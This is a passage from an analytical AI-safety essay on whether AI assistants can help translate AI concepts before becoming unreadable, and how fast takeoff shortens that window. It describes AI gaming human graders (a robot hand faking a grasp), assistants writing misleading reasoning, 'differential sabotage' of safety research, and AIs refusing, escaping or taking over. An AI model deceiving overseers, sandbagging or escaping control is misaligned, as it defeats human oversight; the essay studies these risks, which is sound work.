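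### Recognising the right translation

Christiano and colleagues then ask whether people could skip the science by searching over possible changes to their own picture of the world and adopting whichever one lets them predict best with AI help. But the best picture might not contain a diamond or a robber at all. People would then have an excellent model of the world without knowing where in it to find the things they care about.

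They might not be stuck, though. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that turns the simulation into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the simulation's rules, but people who could watch it run and see themselves walking around in the video might need only a few years to find the parts that correspond to everyday life.

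This suggests an argument for the window:

1. Recognising a correct translation is much easier than discovering one.
2. An assistant therefore only has to propose translations, because people can recognise the right one.
3. An assistant can propose translations at a lower level of capability than it would need for people to take its word for the answer.

If so, U is lower than it looks. Code-breaking shows when this works. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, which allows about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. Anyone who tries the right key on a few lines of text can tell immediately that it is right, because nearly every other key produces gibberish.

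A wrong translation of an AI's concepts can sound sensible. The human simulator gives sensible answers to every question, and when the footage is misleading, its answers are more convincing than the truth. A commenter on *If anyone builds it everyone will plausibly be fine* gives an example from an early experiment in training AI on human approval. A simulated robot hand used an optical illusion to look as though it was holding a ball, because that was easier than holding it and the human graders couldn't tell the difference. The commenter asks readers to imagine the same thing happening with arguments about whether an alignment plan will work.

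Christiano and colleagues aren't satisfied with the recognition argument either. They want to describe how people would know, for any model, that a correspondence was right, but they have no such description.

People can also inspect the proposed translation, as well as judge its answers. If an assistant writes out a rule for working out where the diamond is from the model's internal state, and the rule is short enough to read, a researcher can check whether it is really a human simulator. The recognition argument is therefore most convincing for concepts that have a short definition in the model's terms, as many human concepts do if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right.

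### Whether a translator needs the target's concepts

A simpler argument against the window starts from what translators need to know:

1. Nobody can translate a concept they don't have.
2. So an assistant that translates a target's alien concepts must have those concepts itself.
3. People can't read an assistant that has alien concepts.

If all of this were true, U(m) would be at or above L for every target with alien concepts, so assistants would be unreadable in the cases where people needed them.

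But people can often describe a concept they don't fully have. A colour-blind researcher with an instrument that measures wavelengths can predict which tomatoes other people will call red, including ones nobody has seen yet. She could pass the forty-hour test for reading a concept, although she might not understand why someone thinks two reds clash.

An assistant could also have alien concepts alongside human ones, and people would need to read only the concepts its answer depends on. For oversight, the assistant mostly needs to translate in one direction. It has to identify which of the target's states mean that the diamond is gone, but it doesn't have to explain what else those states represent.

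Defenders of the deferral plan can add that an assistant doesn't have to be as capable as its target to study it. Researchers can copy the target, run it on the same input thousands of times, change one internal quantity at a time and store the results outside the assistant's memory. Claude Sonnet 5's work on a slightly more capable model is an encouraging example, though Sonnet 5 didn't interpret that model's internal states.

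Simon Lermen doubts that this extends to interpretation. In a comment on Rogero's (2025) essay *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, he suggests that a language model may be unable, even in principle, to fully interpret another of similar capability. He compares this to asking one person to understand another's thoughts perfectly. He may be right, but we can find out what a colleague means by "finished" without understanding her perfectly. The deferral plan requires translations of particular concepts, and Lermen's comparison gives no reason to think that each of these is impossible.

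### The ordering error

Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, in *The Compendium*, accuse iterative plans of an ordering error: the plans assume that alignment gets solved along the way. Applied to concept translation, the charge is that the plan is circular:

1. The plan relies on an assistant to find a method for reading AI concepts.
2. People can rely on the assistant's judgement only if they can already read its concepts.
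3. So the plan needs a method for reading AI concepts before it can start.

*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* makes the related complaint that by leaving alignment to AI, AI companies admit they can't solve it themselves. They therefore propose to solve a problem of unknown difficulty with a technique nobody has ever used. This is a good reason not to be confident in the plan, but it doesn't show whether U is above L.

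The plan is circular only if the first useful assistant is as hard to read as the systems that come later. If it is easier, the plan resembles a proof by induction. People read the first assistant with the tools they have, and each readable assistant then helps make the next one readable. Either step could fail.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, defends the equivalent first step for alignment in his comments on Rogero's essay. He agrees that humans would find it hard to align wildly superhuman AI directly, but thinks it might be much easier to align systems only just capable enough to take over safety research. These systems would have to pursue the aims people intended while doing safety research and managing the situation, even on open-ended tasks that are hard to check, though they wouldn't have to share human values completely. They would also need what he calls "mundane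 reflective stability", meaning that an AI doesn't decide to conspire against people once it understands its own motives and options better. He expects this to be hard, but thinks it reasonably likely that AIs at this level won't scheme by default, and that further effort could substantially improve the odds.

Greenblatt's aim would make concept translation easier too. Before the handoff, people would have to answer only a few questions about one generation of assistants, rather than find a method that works on every future model. But those questions are about the assistant's own aims and standards, which will be among the first concepts people can't read if Yudkowsky is right about which concepts diverge most from ours. Greenblatt says people might manage without reflective stability by aggressively monitoring the AI's thoughts, but he finds that scary and doesn't think it would scale.

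Rogero doesn't accept that weaker systems are easier to align. He argues that nobody can engineer specific goals into any AI, weak or powerful. He thinks that thoroughly aligning even a weak AI would take such a deep understanding of how minds work that most of it would carry over to superintelligence. If so, the first step would be about as hard as the whole problem, and the ordering charge would be right. But he means full alignment with human values, and he concedes that it would be "a different matter" if Greenblatt only wanted systems that aren't egregiously misaligned. Greenblatt replied that he wants something much weaker than full alignment, so they are partly talking about different goals.

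### Clever enough to help, too weak to rebel

Rogero's own argument is that no AI will be able to solve alignment and yet be unable to rebel:

1. Any instructions contain conflicts and ambiguities, so an AI that can solve alignment must be good at reconciling competing aims.
2. Such an AI will spend what amounts to years thinking about the motives of AIs, and will almost certainly notice that its own aims differ from human values.
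3. It will then refuse to help or try to escape, and it will probably be capable enough to succeed.

He is more than 90% confident that an AI smart enough to solve alignment would also be smart enough to wonder why it should do so. He gives a 2% chance that AI companies can find and maintain a level of capability at which an AI can solve alignment but won't notice and act on its own misalignment. He calls that combination "an unstable equilibrium at best".

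Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, replied that he doesn't imagine the AIs being unaware of their misalignment, but thinks developers can get useful work out of them anyway. Greenblatt asked why Rogero assumes that the AI's goals are misaligned. Rogero answered that if developers could already build a powerful AI without misaligned goals, they wouldn't need it to solve alignment. Greenblatt accepts that if people handed safety research over completely, the AIs would be able to take over almost by definition, but he thinks less capable AIs could still do a lot of helpful work while people kept them under control.

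Much of this changes if the question is whether the AI is readable. An assistant that can escape may still be readable, so its ability to rebel doesn't affect the order of U and L. An assistant that understands its own motives might even be easier to read, because it could explain them.

An assistant that could explain its concepts to people might not do so. If it hides its aims by writing misleading reasoning, people who rely on that text will lose the ability to understand the assistant sooner than its capability alone would suggest. They would then have to examine its internals.

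Part of Rogero's argument about instability also still applies. He argues that an AI changes during the work without any further training, just by thinking for long enough. An assistant's concepts could change in a similar way. While studying a strange target, the assistant may invent concepts to describe what it finds, and then start to reason in them. It could be readable at the start of the project and unreadable at the end, even though its parameters are the same. Researchers could restart it often and make it explain each new concept before using it, but that would slow the work.

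Rogero also quotes a colleague's list of what might happen if people used slightly superhuman AIs for alignment research. The AIs might turn against their developers, admit that they are stumped, visibly get nowhere, or be confidently wrong. Only the first requires hostile aims. The other three mean that the assistant is still below U. If it is confidently wrong, people may wrongly believe that it has passed U, and they could then spend the window following its bad advice even though they can still read it.

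### Many copies of a human-level assistant

Olah's curve puts models at their most readable around human level. An assistant at that level may be no better at concept translation than the humans who have failed to solve it. Defenders of the plan answer that it doesn't have to be:

1. Once a developer has one human-level assistant, it can run many copies.
2. Together, the copies can do more research than any human team.
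3. Concept translation is the kind of problem that more labour can solve.

People disagree most about the last of these. Lermen compares alignment to an excavation site. It might be all sand, which enough workers could shovel away, but he thinks it more likely that there is bedrock underneath, which only genius-level breakthroughs would get through. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that AI safety needs several layers of defence and a lot of infrastructure work, rather than one brilliant idea that an AI scientist has to discover.

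*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* rejects the plan of building an AI scientist to solve alignment before anyone deploys powerful AI. One reason is that it expects powerful agents to be in use at scale by the time AI can do expert-level research on its own. Readable assistants could still exist then, but they would be translating the concepts of systems that were already in use.

*The Problem* also doubts that AI will stay at human level for long, partly because developers can sometimes give it ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. Even if AI did stay there, more copies would help only if people could recognise good work. Suppose each of 50,000 copies has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the right translation of some concept. On average, five will find it, and there is a 99% chance that at least one will. But if reviewers accept 1% of the wrong translations,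 they will accept about 500 wrong ones along with the five right ones, so a translation that passes review has only about a 1% chance of being right.

Doubling the number of copies doubles both figures and leaves the odds unchanged. Reviewers would have to cut their error rate to about one in 10,000 to reach even odds. Copies can help with this by building better tests, but they make it harder if they all share the same blind spot.

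### A care home and two concepts

The order can also differ between concepts, even when the same assistant does the work. Suppose a care home uses a model that schedules its staff by predicting what the sensors in each room will show. The managers want to know when a resident is lying on the floor and when a resident is being neglected. They ask each new generation of assistant to find both concepts in the model. The numbers here are invented:

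| Concept | First useful generation | First unreadable generation | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the floor | 3 | 9 | Generations 3 to 8 |
| Neglected | 7 | 5 | None |

The third-generation assistant does well with falls. It compares nights when staff found someone on the floor with ordinary nights, and finds a quantity inside the model that distinguishes them. When the assistant increases that quantity, the model sends a carer to the room. To test the translation, a volunteer lies down behind a bed where the camera can't see her. The managers can follow every step because the assistant uses "floor" in the same sense they do.

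Neglect is harder, because a resident who has been alone for six hours may be neglected or may have asked for some peace. The third generation produces a rule that agrees with inspectors on every past case. But the rule predicts what an inspector would conclude from the staff's records, so it is wrong when the staff have written them to look good.

The seventh generation can tell the two situations apart. It classes a new case as neglect because the case resembles earlier ones "in the respects that matter". Since the fifth generation, though, the managers haven't been able to work out which respects the assistants treat as relevant, so they can't tell whether the translation is correct.

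If the managers had started earlier, the assistants might have become useful before they became unreadable. If residents, families and inspectors had spent a year discussing hard cases and writing down their reasons, perhaps the fourth generation of assistants could have used that work. The managers would then have had one generation that was both useful and readable.

Perhaps the managers don't need to translate "neglected". Christiano and colleagues argue that answers to narrow, unambiguous questions about the world may be enough to define an acceptable goal, even for a very powerful AI. The managers could ask whether a resident has eaten, how long she waited after calling for help and whether she asked to be left alone, and then decide for themselves whether she was neglected. That works if their questions cover the important ways to neglect someone. Otherwise, the schedule could look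 good on every question while residents suffer in some way nobody asked about.

### The premises that decide the order

Most of the disagreement depends on whether people can recognise a correct translation when they don't already know the answer. If they can, an assistant only has to propose good candidates, and many copies of a modest assistant could be enough. The ordering charge would also be much weaker, because people could check the assistant's work without relying on its judgement. If they can't, extra labour mostly produces more convincing mistakes. Experiments with planted concepts could provide some evidence on whether people can recognise correct translations.

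The other important premise is that the first useful assistant is easier to read than the systems that come after it. Greenblatt and Rogero disagree about the equivalent claim for alignment. For concept translation, whether the premise holds probably depends on the concept. An assistant that can judge a translation of "neglected" may need standards of its own that people already find hard to read, while one that translates "on the floor" needs little that people don't share.

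Someone could accept that explaining a model costs far more than training it, and that a capable assistant might rebel, and still believe that U is below L. Those arguments are about whether people can afford to use the window and can use it safely. U is probably below L for physical concepts, but the order may well be reversed for concepts of value, unless people can recognise a good translation without understanding the standards the assistant used to choose it.

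## How long the window would last, and what a fast takeoff does to it

Assistants could become useful before they become unreadable and still run out of time. How long they have depends on the distance between the usefulness threshold U and the legibility limit L, and on v, the rate at which capability rises:

t_L − t_U = (L − U) / v

At twice the speed, the window lasts half as long. If the speed changes along the way, we have to add up the time that each small gain in capability takes. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, does this for AI systems that help to build their successors. If v(c) is the speed at capability c, the sum becomes an integral:

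t_L − t_U = ∫ dc / v(c), from c = U to c = L

AI would spend most of the window in the ranges of capability where it improves slowly. The window's length therefore depends heavily on whether progress speeds up before the window opens or only near its end.

Both formulas assume that developers always use their newest model as the assistant, so they understate how long people have if an older, readable model is still good enough to study the new ones.

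### Yardsticks for capability

The formula needs a unit of capability, and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures one called the time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

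GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. METR estimates that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so it is natural to measure distance in doublings. From 2019 to 2025, a doubling took about seven months. METR (2026) estimated 89 days for the period since 2024 when it introduced its current set of tasks, but later corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' results by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

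The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributes part of the recent speed to developers spending a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. That share can't keep growing for long once it is large.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most research, with clear instructions and results that a program can usually score. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole, and it expects time horizons in different kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. So a model that can do programming that would take a person a week may not be able to do concept translation of the same length.

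Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's figure of 14 for the trend since September 2024. If U and L were 20 points apart, the window would last about 17 months at the trend rate. The index has risen steadily over the past two years, with no sign yet of a runaway acceleration.

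Neither yardstick measures legibility. A closer one is the time horizon of models that aren't allowed to write out their reasoning, since this reasoning leaves no text for people to check. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates this horizon from 43 benchmarks. Without a chain of thought, frontier models such as GPT-5.5 have a 50% chance of answering questions that take people about three minutes, and this horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. If L depended mainly on unwritten reasoning, the window would close more slowly than METR's main trend suggests.

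### A window with assumed thresholds

Nobody has measured U or L in hours, so this example assumes that an assistant becomes useful for concept translation when its time horizon reaches 40 hours (a working week) and becomes unreadable at 2,000 hours (a working year). The time horizon doubles about 5.6 times between those two points, since log₂(2,000/40) ≈ 5.6.

| Assumed pace of progress | Length of the window |
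|---|---|
| A doubling every 7 months | 3.3 years |
| A doubling every 4 months | 23 months |
| A doubling every 89 days | 16 months |
| First doubling in 4 months, each later one 10% shorter | 18 months |
| First doubling in 4 months, each later one 30% shorter | 12 months |

In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that even an unlimited number of doublings would take only 13.3 months. Raising L from 2,000 hours to 2 million would then add less than two months to the window.

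At a steady pace, moderate errors in the thresholds have a limited effect on the window's length. If L is really 4,000 hours, the window gains one doubling, or four months in the second row. But if L is only 80 hours, the whole window lasts just one doubling. Both assumed thresholds are above 16 hours, so METR's current tasks couldn't reliably show that an assistant had reached either.

### Fitting the work into the window

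Suppose concept translation would take human researchers 36 months. Assistants can speed up most of this work, but some of it has to go at human speed. People have to decide which test would convince them, learn a new concept before they can learn the next one, and argue about cases that their own concepts leave open. If h is the human-paced share of the programme, and assistants do the rest s times faster, the programme takes

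T = 36 × (h + (1 − h)/s) months

If one-fifth of the work happens at human speed and the rest goes ten times faster, the research takes about 10 months, which fits within the 23-month window. But if AI progress speeds up by a factor of about 2.2 and the research doesn't, the window shrinks to 10 months.

However fast AI assistants become, the human-paced part of the work still takes 7.2 months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI matches expert researchers, one developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. If they are right, there would be plenty of labour for the part AI can speed up, and the human-paced part would take nearly all of the remaining time.

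One-fifth is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it:

| Human-paced share | Programme with the rest 10 times faster | Shortest possible programme | Speed-up in AI progress that makes a 23-month window too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 months | 1.8 months | 4.3 times |
| 20% | 10 months | 7.2 months | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 20 months | 18 months | 1.1 times |

Hiring more people can speed up some of the human work. If 500 concepts each took a person forty hours to read, the reading would take 20,000 hours, but a hundred trained readers could finish it in five working weeks. Hiring doesn't help with steps that must happen in order, such as revising a definition after doctors object to it. Preparation can help with those, because people can have some of the arguments before the window opens.

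### Does faster AI also mean faster safety research?

A common reply to worries about a fast takeoff is that AI will speed up safety research as well as capabilities research. Carlsmith describes this as two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI helps developers build still more capable AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next level of capability safe. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it.

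The reply is wrong because the human-paced part of the programme doesn't speed up. If all the research sped up equally, the window and the programme could both shrink to a tenth of their length and fit together as well as before. At ordinary speed, the 3.3-year window is long enough for the 36-month programme. But if AI speeds up its own progress and the assistants' share of the translation work by the same factor, the programme no longer fits once that factor passes about 1.5.

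Defenders of the reply can point out that capabilities research has slow parts too. Chan and colleagues describe four things that slow it down: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and some processes take time. Training a frontier model, for example, can take three months or more.

If a fifth of capabilities research also stayed at ordinary speed, the 3.3-year window would still last at least 7.9 months. The translation programme could shrink to 7.2 months, so it would fit with less than a month to spare. The reply therefore depends on whether capabilities research or translation research has the larger share that stays at ordinary speed.

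The share of work that stays slow when AI automates the rest is probably larger in translation research than in capabilities research. Chan and colleagues expect AI developers to automate their own research before most other work, partly because so much of it is digital and has clear measures of success. There is no such measure for choosing between two translations that agree on every clear case. But capabilities research usually needs larger training runs, while many interpretability experiments can use an existing model. Nobody has measured how much of the work in either field would stay slow.

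The assistants' work could also lengthen the window as they go, because better tools for reading models raise L. If L rises at rate w while capability rises at rate v, the distance that matters closes at v − w:

t_L − t_U = (L − U) / (v − w)

Here L is the limit on the day the window opens. If capability doubles every four months and new tools double the limit every eight months, the window lasts 45 months instead of 23. If the limit's growth rate, w, ever matches capability's growth rate, v, the window never closes.

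A fast takeoff can undo this too. Suppose capability starts to rise ten times faster and assistants do four-fifths of the tool-building ten times faster, but the remaining fifth stays at human speed. L then rises only about 3.6 times faster than before, and the 45-month window shrinks to less than three months. To prevent this, people would have to build L-raising tools well before progress accelerates, or find ways to judge new tools using little human time.

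### Acceleration and sudden jumps

In all these examples, AI passes through every level between U and L, however quickly. If it jumped from below U to above L, there would be no window, and faster research wouldn't help.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies partly on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities won't make large jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. The plan makes no assumption about how fast capabilities will grow in calendar time. Shah, Irpan and colleagues find it plausible that automated research will set off a runaway feedback loop, which would leave very little time to notice and fix problems, and they say AI may then have to take on more of the safety work.

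If their assumption holds, a developer that increases its inputs in small steps will get an assistant inside the window whenever U < L. But the assumption doesn't imply that the developer will take small steps, and it doesn't determine how long the assistant will stay near the frontier.

Ord's distinction between doubling time and generation time shows how steady acceleration can turn into a jump. Generation time is the time from one AI system to the successor it helps build. If a company releases a model every four months and capability also doubles every four months, five or six generations fall inside the assumed window. If the doubling time falls to three weeks but releases stay four months apart, each new model is nearly six doublings ahead of the last, so one release could cross the whole window.

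Ord lists larger jumps in capability between releases among the dangers of self-improving AI, because society would lose the chance to learn from systems of intermediate power. Researchers would also lose the chance to use those systems as assistants they can still understand. Long training runs slow progress overall, but if algorithms keep improving during a run, the next model may be much further ahead of the last one.

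Developers can take smaller steps by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, which Chan and colleagues mention as a way around long training runs. If capability is continuous in its inputs, a developer that has overshot the window could also go back and train a weaker model. That assistant would be inside the window but already much less capable than the systems it has to study.

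GPT-6 Astra may be an example of a jump on a measure close to legibility. By the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, the time horizon without a chain of thought rose by 3.1 doublings with this one model. At the historical rate of one doubling a year, that would have taken about three years. The institute's estimate may be too high, and the historical rate comes from a different set of questions. Still, L could arrive sooner than a smooth trend in overall capability suggests.

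### How much AI is speeding up its own development

A fast takeoff would most likely come from AI doing AI research. AI companies report that AI already does a growing share of this work. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

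A rise like that doesn't mean progress has sped up by the same amount. If the 26% now took no time and the rest took as long as before, Anthropic's research would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true speedup could be higher because AI also helps with the other 74%, or lower if the work that AI leads never limited the pace of the company's research.

The most careful attempt to work out whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress even if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stayed the same. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than one:

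1. The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it to 1.
2. The second quantity is how much each extra point on Epoch's index adds to research effort.
3. The third is how much better algorithms raise the index. They estimate about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each point on the index has to add about 15% to research productivity. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, and get about 9% a point. At 15% a point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive.

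They think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the feedback has probably been weaker than 9% implies. But they think it is getting stronger. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power that AI uses for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. The calculation averages over the past year and a half, and the most recent models could already be closer to 15% than that average is.

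Even a self-sustaining acceleration might soon stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and give the example of an algorithm with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half of the computing power, AI can at most double the algorithm's efficiency, even if the part it can improve ends up using no computing power at all. Where a spurt ends matters for the deferral plan, because one that stalls between U and L would leave people with a readable and useful assistant for some time, while a slightly longer one could carry AI past L.

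### What an intelligence explosion would do to the window

Chan and colleagues estimate how quickly progress could accelerate if AI did all AI research. They use r, which compares the extra progress from a growing AI workforce with the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Historical data from three fields of AI research gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9.

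At those values, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times faster than today, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

How much a fast takeoff shortens the window depends on when the window opens. Suppose time horizons double every four months at first, then accelerate in step with software progress. If AI passes U on the day full automation begins, the window shrinks from 23 months to about 14, which is still long enough for the 10-month programme. If AI passes U 17 months later, when progress is already more than ten times faster and still accelerating, the window lasts little more than a month, which is too short even for the human-paced work alone, which would take 7.2 months.

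So developers who want to use the window need U to come early relative to the automation of AI research. U may come late, because AI assistants have so far done best on problems with a score to improve, which are common in AI research, and have done badly at the open-ended judgement that concept translation requires. Any preparation that lowers U would start the window earlier, when AI progress is slower.

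Chan and colleagues' estimate is shaky, as they acknowledge. For two of the three fields, the range of plausible values for r extends below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to research may have needed bigger computers. If so, r would be lower in an explosion driven by software alone. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them could raise r.

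Some models of self-improvement predict infinite capability at a finite date. Ord shows that this can happen only if generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, which he considers highly unlikely. Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, and Daniel Eth had studied a case for Forethought, a research organisation, in which each AI shortens the training of the next. According to Ord, they don't suggest this could go on indefinitely either. But the window would close long before capability approached infinity. In the assumed example it is 5.6 doublings wide, and an explosion could easily go that far before reaching any fundamental limit.

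### When forecasters expect the acceleration

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project publishes regular forecasts of a milestone it calls the automated coder. AI reaches it when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This milestone is a sign that AI research is about to speed up, though it isn't the same as U.

These forecasts have moved a lot. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A few months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update shortened the forecasts slightly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 forecast titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027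 After All". Because the forecasts can shift by years within twelve months, a company can't rely on them to know whether it has one year or three to prepare.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues extend METR's recent trend and find that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. In the assumed example, a three-month project, or about 500 working hours, falls well within the window. But the extrapolation extends the 89-day trend far beyond the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably.

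Other forecasters expect all of this to take much longer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that, if artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predictions) in 2047. The definition is demanding, since AI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

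A late date would give people more time to prepare, but it wouldn't by itself lengthen the window. AI could improve slowly until 2045 and then cross from U to L in six months. Forecasts of speed are more relevant. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. A threefold speed-up would cut the 23-month window to 7.5 months, only slightly more than the 7.2 months the human-paced work takes. On these numbers, the chance of a window too short to use was low but far from negligible, and the forecasters gave them before most of the 2026 evidence was available.

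### Amodei's timetable for interpretability

Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) compared how soon people would be able to read models with how soon they would need to. He said he would bet strongly on having an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably diagnoses problems even in very advanced models, within five to ten years. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. His earliest date for the scan was therefore about four years after his earliest date for such AI. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

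Amodei's scan would do less than full concept translation in some ways and more in others, but his timetable is one of the few that someone in charge of such research has published. About a year and a half of it has passed, so if the work is on schedule, three and a half to eight and a half years remain. Suppose again that a fifth of the remaining work is human-paced and AI assistants do the rest ten times faster. It would then take 12 to 29 months. Twelve months would fit into the 23-month window even if AI progress became almost twice as fast, but 29 months wouldn't fit even at the present pace, unless people finished some of the work before the window opened.

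That may be too pessimistic if the remaining work needs less human time than assumed, or too optimistic if Amodei's estimate already counted on help from AI. He also thought interpretability would become useful by degrees, since each advance lets people find more of the problems in a model. When he wrote, researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more. For the deferral plan, the first advances to aim for are those that help people interpret the assistants themselves, because every later result depends on those assistants.

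## How uneven capabilities change the window

So far we have treated an AI's capability as a single number. Carlsmith introduced this scale in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* as part of a "highly simplified toy model", and it combines what AI systems can do with what people allow them to do. Wentworth called using a single number acceptable only in a toy model. Carlsmith replied that he had tried more complicated versions and decided that the simple one was useful enough to justify what it left out.

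Measuring capability with a single score does little harm while a system's skills rise together. But a system might prove theorems that few mathematicians could and still misjudge whether an experiment has settled a question. Two systems with the same overall score can then differ in how much they help translate concepts and in how well people can understand them.

### From two thresholds to many

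A capability profile gives a system's level at each skill separately. Translation research needs several skills, and an assistant has to be good enough at each. Let uᵢ be the date when assistants become good enough at skill i. They can't do the whole job until they have the last of these skills, so the window opens at the latest of the dates:

t_U = max uᵢ, over the skills the research needs

Reading works the other way round. Let ℓₖ be the date when people can no longer read assistants' concepts of kind k. An explanation that uses several kinds of concept becomes unreadable as soon as one of them does, so the window closes at the earliest of these dates:

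t_L = min ℓₖ, over the kinds of concept the assistants' answers depend on

The window for translation may well close first in the domain where AI is strongest, because that is where AI has moved furthest beyond what people know.

Unevenness therefore shortens the window even if the average dates stay the same. The previous section's example had a window of 23 months with a doubling every four months. If the dates for individual skills and kinds of concept vary by up to six months on either side of their averages, the last skill arrives six months late and the first kind of concept becomes unreadable six months early, which leaves a window of 11 months.

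In practice the loss may be smaller. People can supply a missing skill themselves, although that part of the work then goes at human speed. And if they can check an assistant's results in some domain without understanding the assistant's concepts, losing the ability to read those concepts matters less.

People may also misjudge which tasks an assistant is good at. One of Carlsmith's main worries about using AI for safety is "differential sabotage", in which power-seeking AIs deliberately do worse at safety research than at other work. Their developers would see excellent engineering and poor judgement, and might conclude that the window hadn't opened yet.

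### Engineering skill first

Suppose assistants master the engineering side of translation research in January 2028. The same skills let them do much of AI development, so progress speeds up. Eighteen months later, people can no longer understand new assistants' concepts. The table compares two cases that differ only in when assistants acquire conceptual skill, meaning the judgement to choose between translations, state their limits and decide unclear cases. All the dates are assumptions.

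| Event | Both skills arrive together | Engineering arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Assistants can do the engineering, and AI progress speeds up | January 2028 | January 2028 |
| Assistants can do the conceptual work | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| People can no longer read new assistants | July 2029 | July 2029 |
| Length of the window | 18 months | 6 months |

Assistants would still be some help during 2028, because they could build tools, search for candidate representations and run interventions while people did the conceptual work. But if relying on people for that work raised the human-paced share of the programme from a fifth to a half, the research would take 20 months instead of 10, and people would have only 18 months before they could no longer read new assistants.

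Carlsmith calls it "uneven capability arrival" when the skills needed to use AI for safety arrive much later than those needed to automate capabilities research. It is one of the three practical problems that worry him most, and he lists it separately from a general shortage of time, which could be fatal even if the skills arrived together. The first profile is so dangerous because engineering skill starts the acceleration that will close the window, while the lack of conceptual skill keeps people from making full use of the window while it is open.

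### Feedback that is safe to collect

Engineering may come first partly because capabilities research offers better feedback. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, Griffin (2026) starts from a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, a company learns most about a drug by giving it to patients, but the drug might kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the cells may not react as patients would.

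For capabilities, a developer can move gradually towards direct training. Someone who wants an AI that is good at business could reward it for increasing the value of a virtual trading account, then of a real one, then of a company. The financial and legal risks grow at each stage, but even an irresponsible developer could probably learn something from the last stage and carry on.

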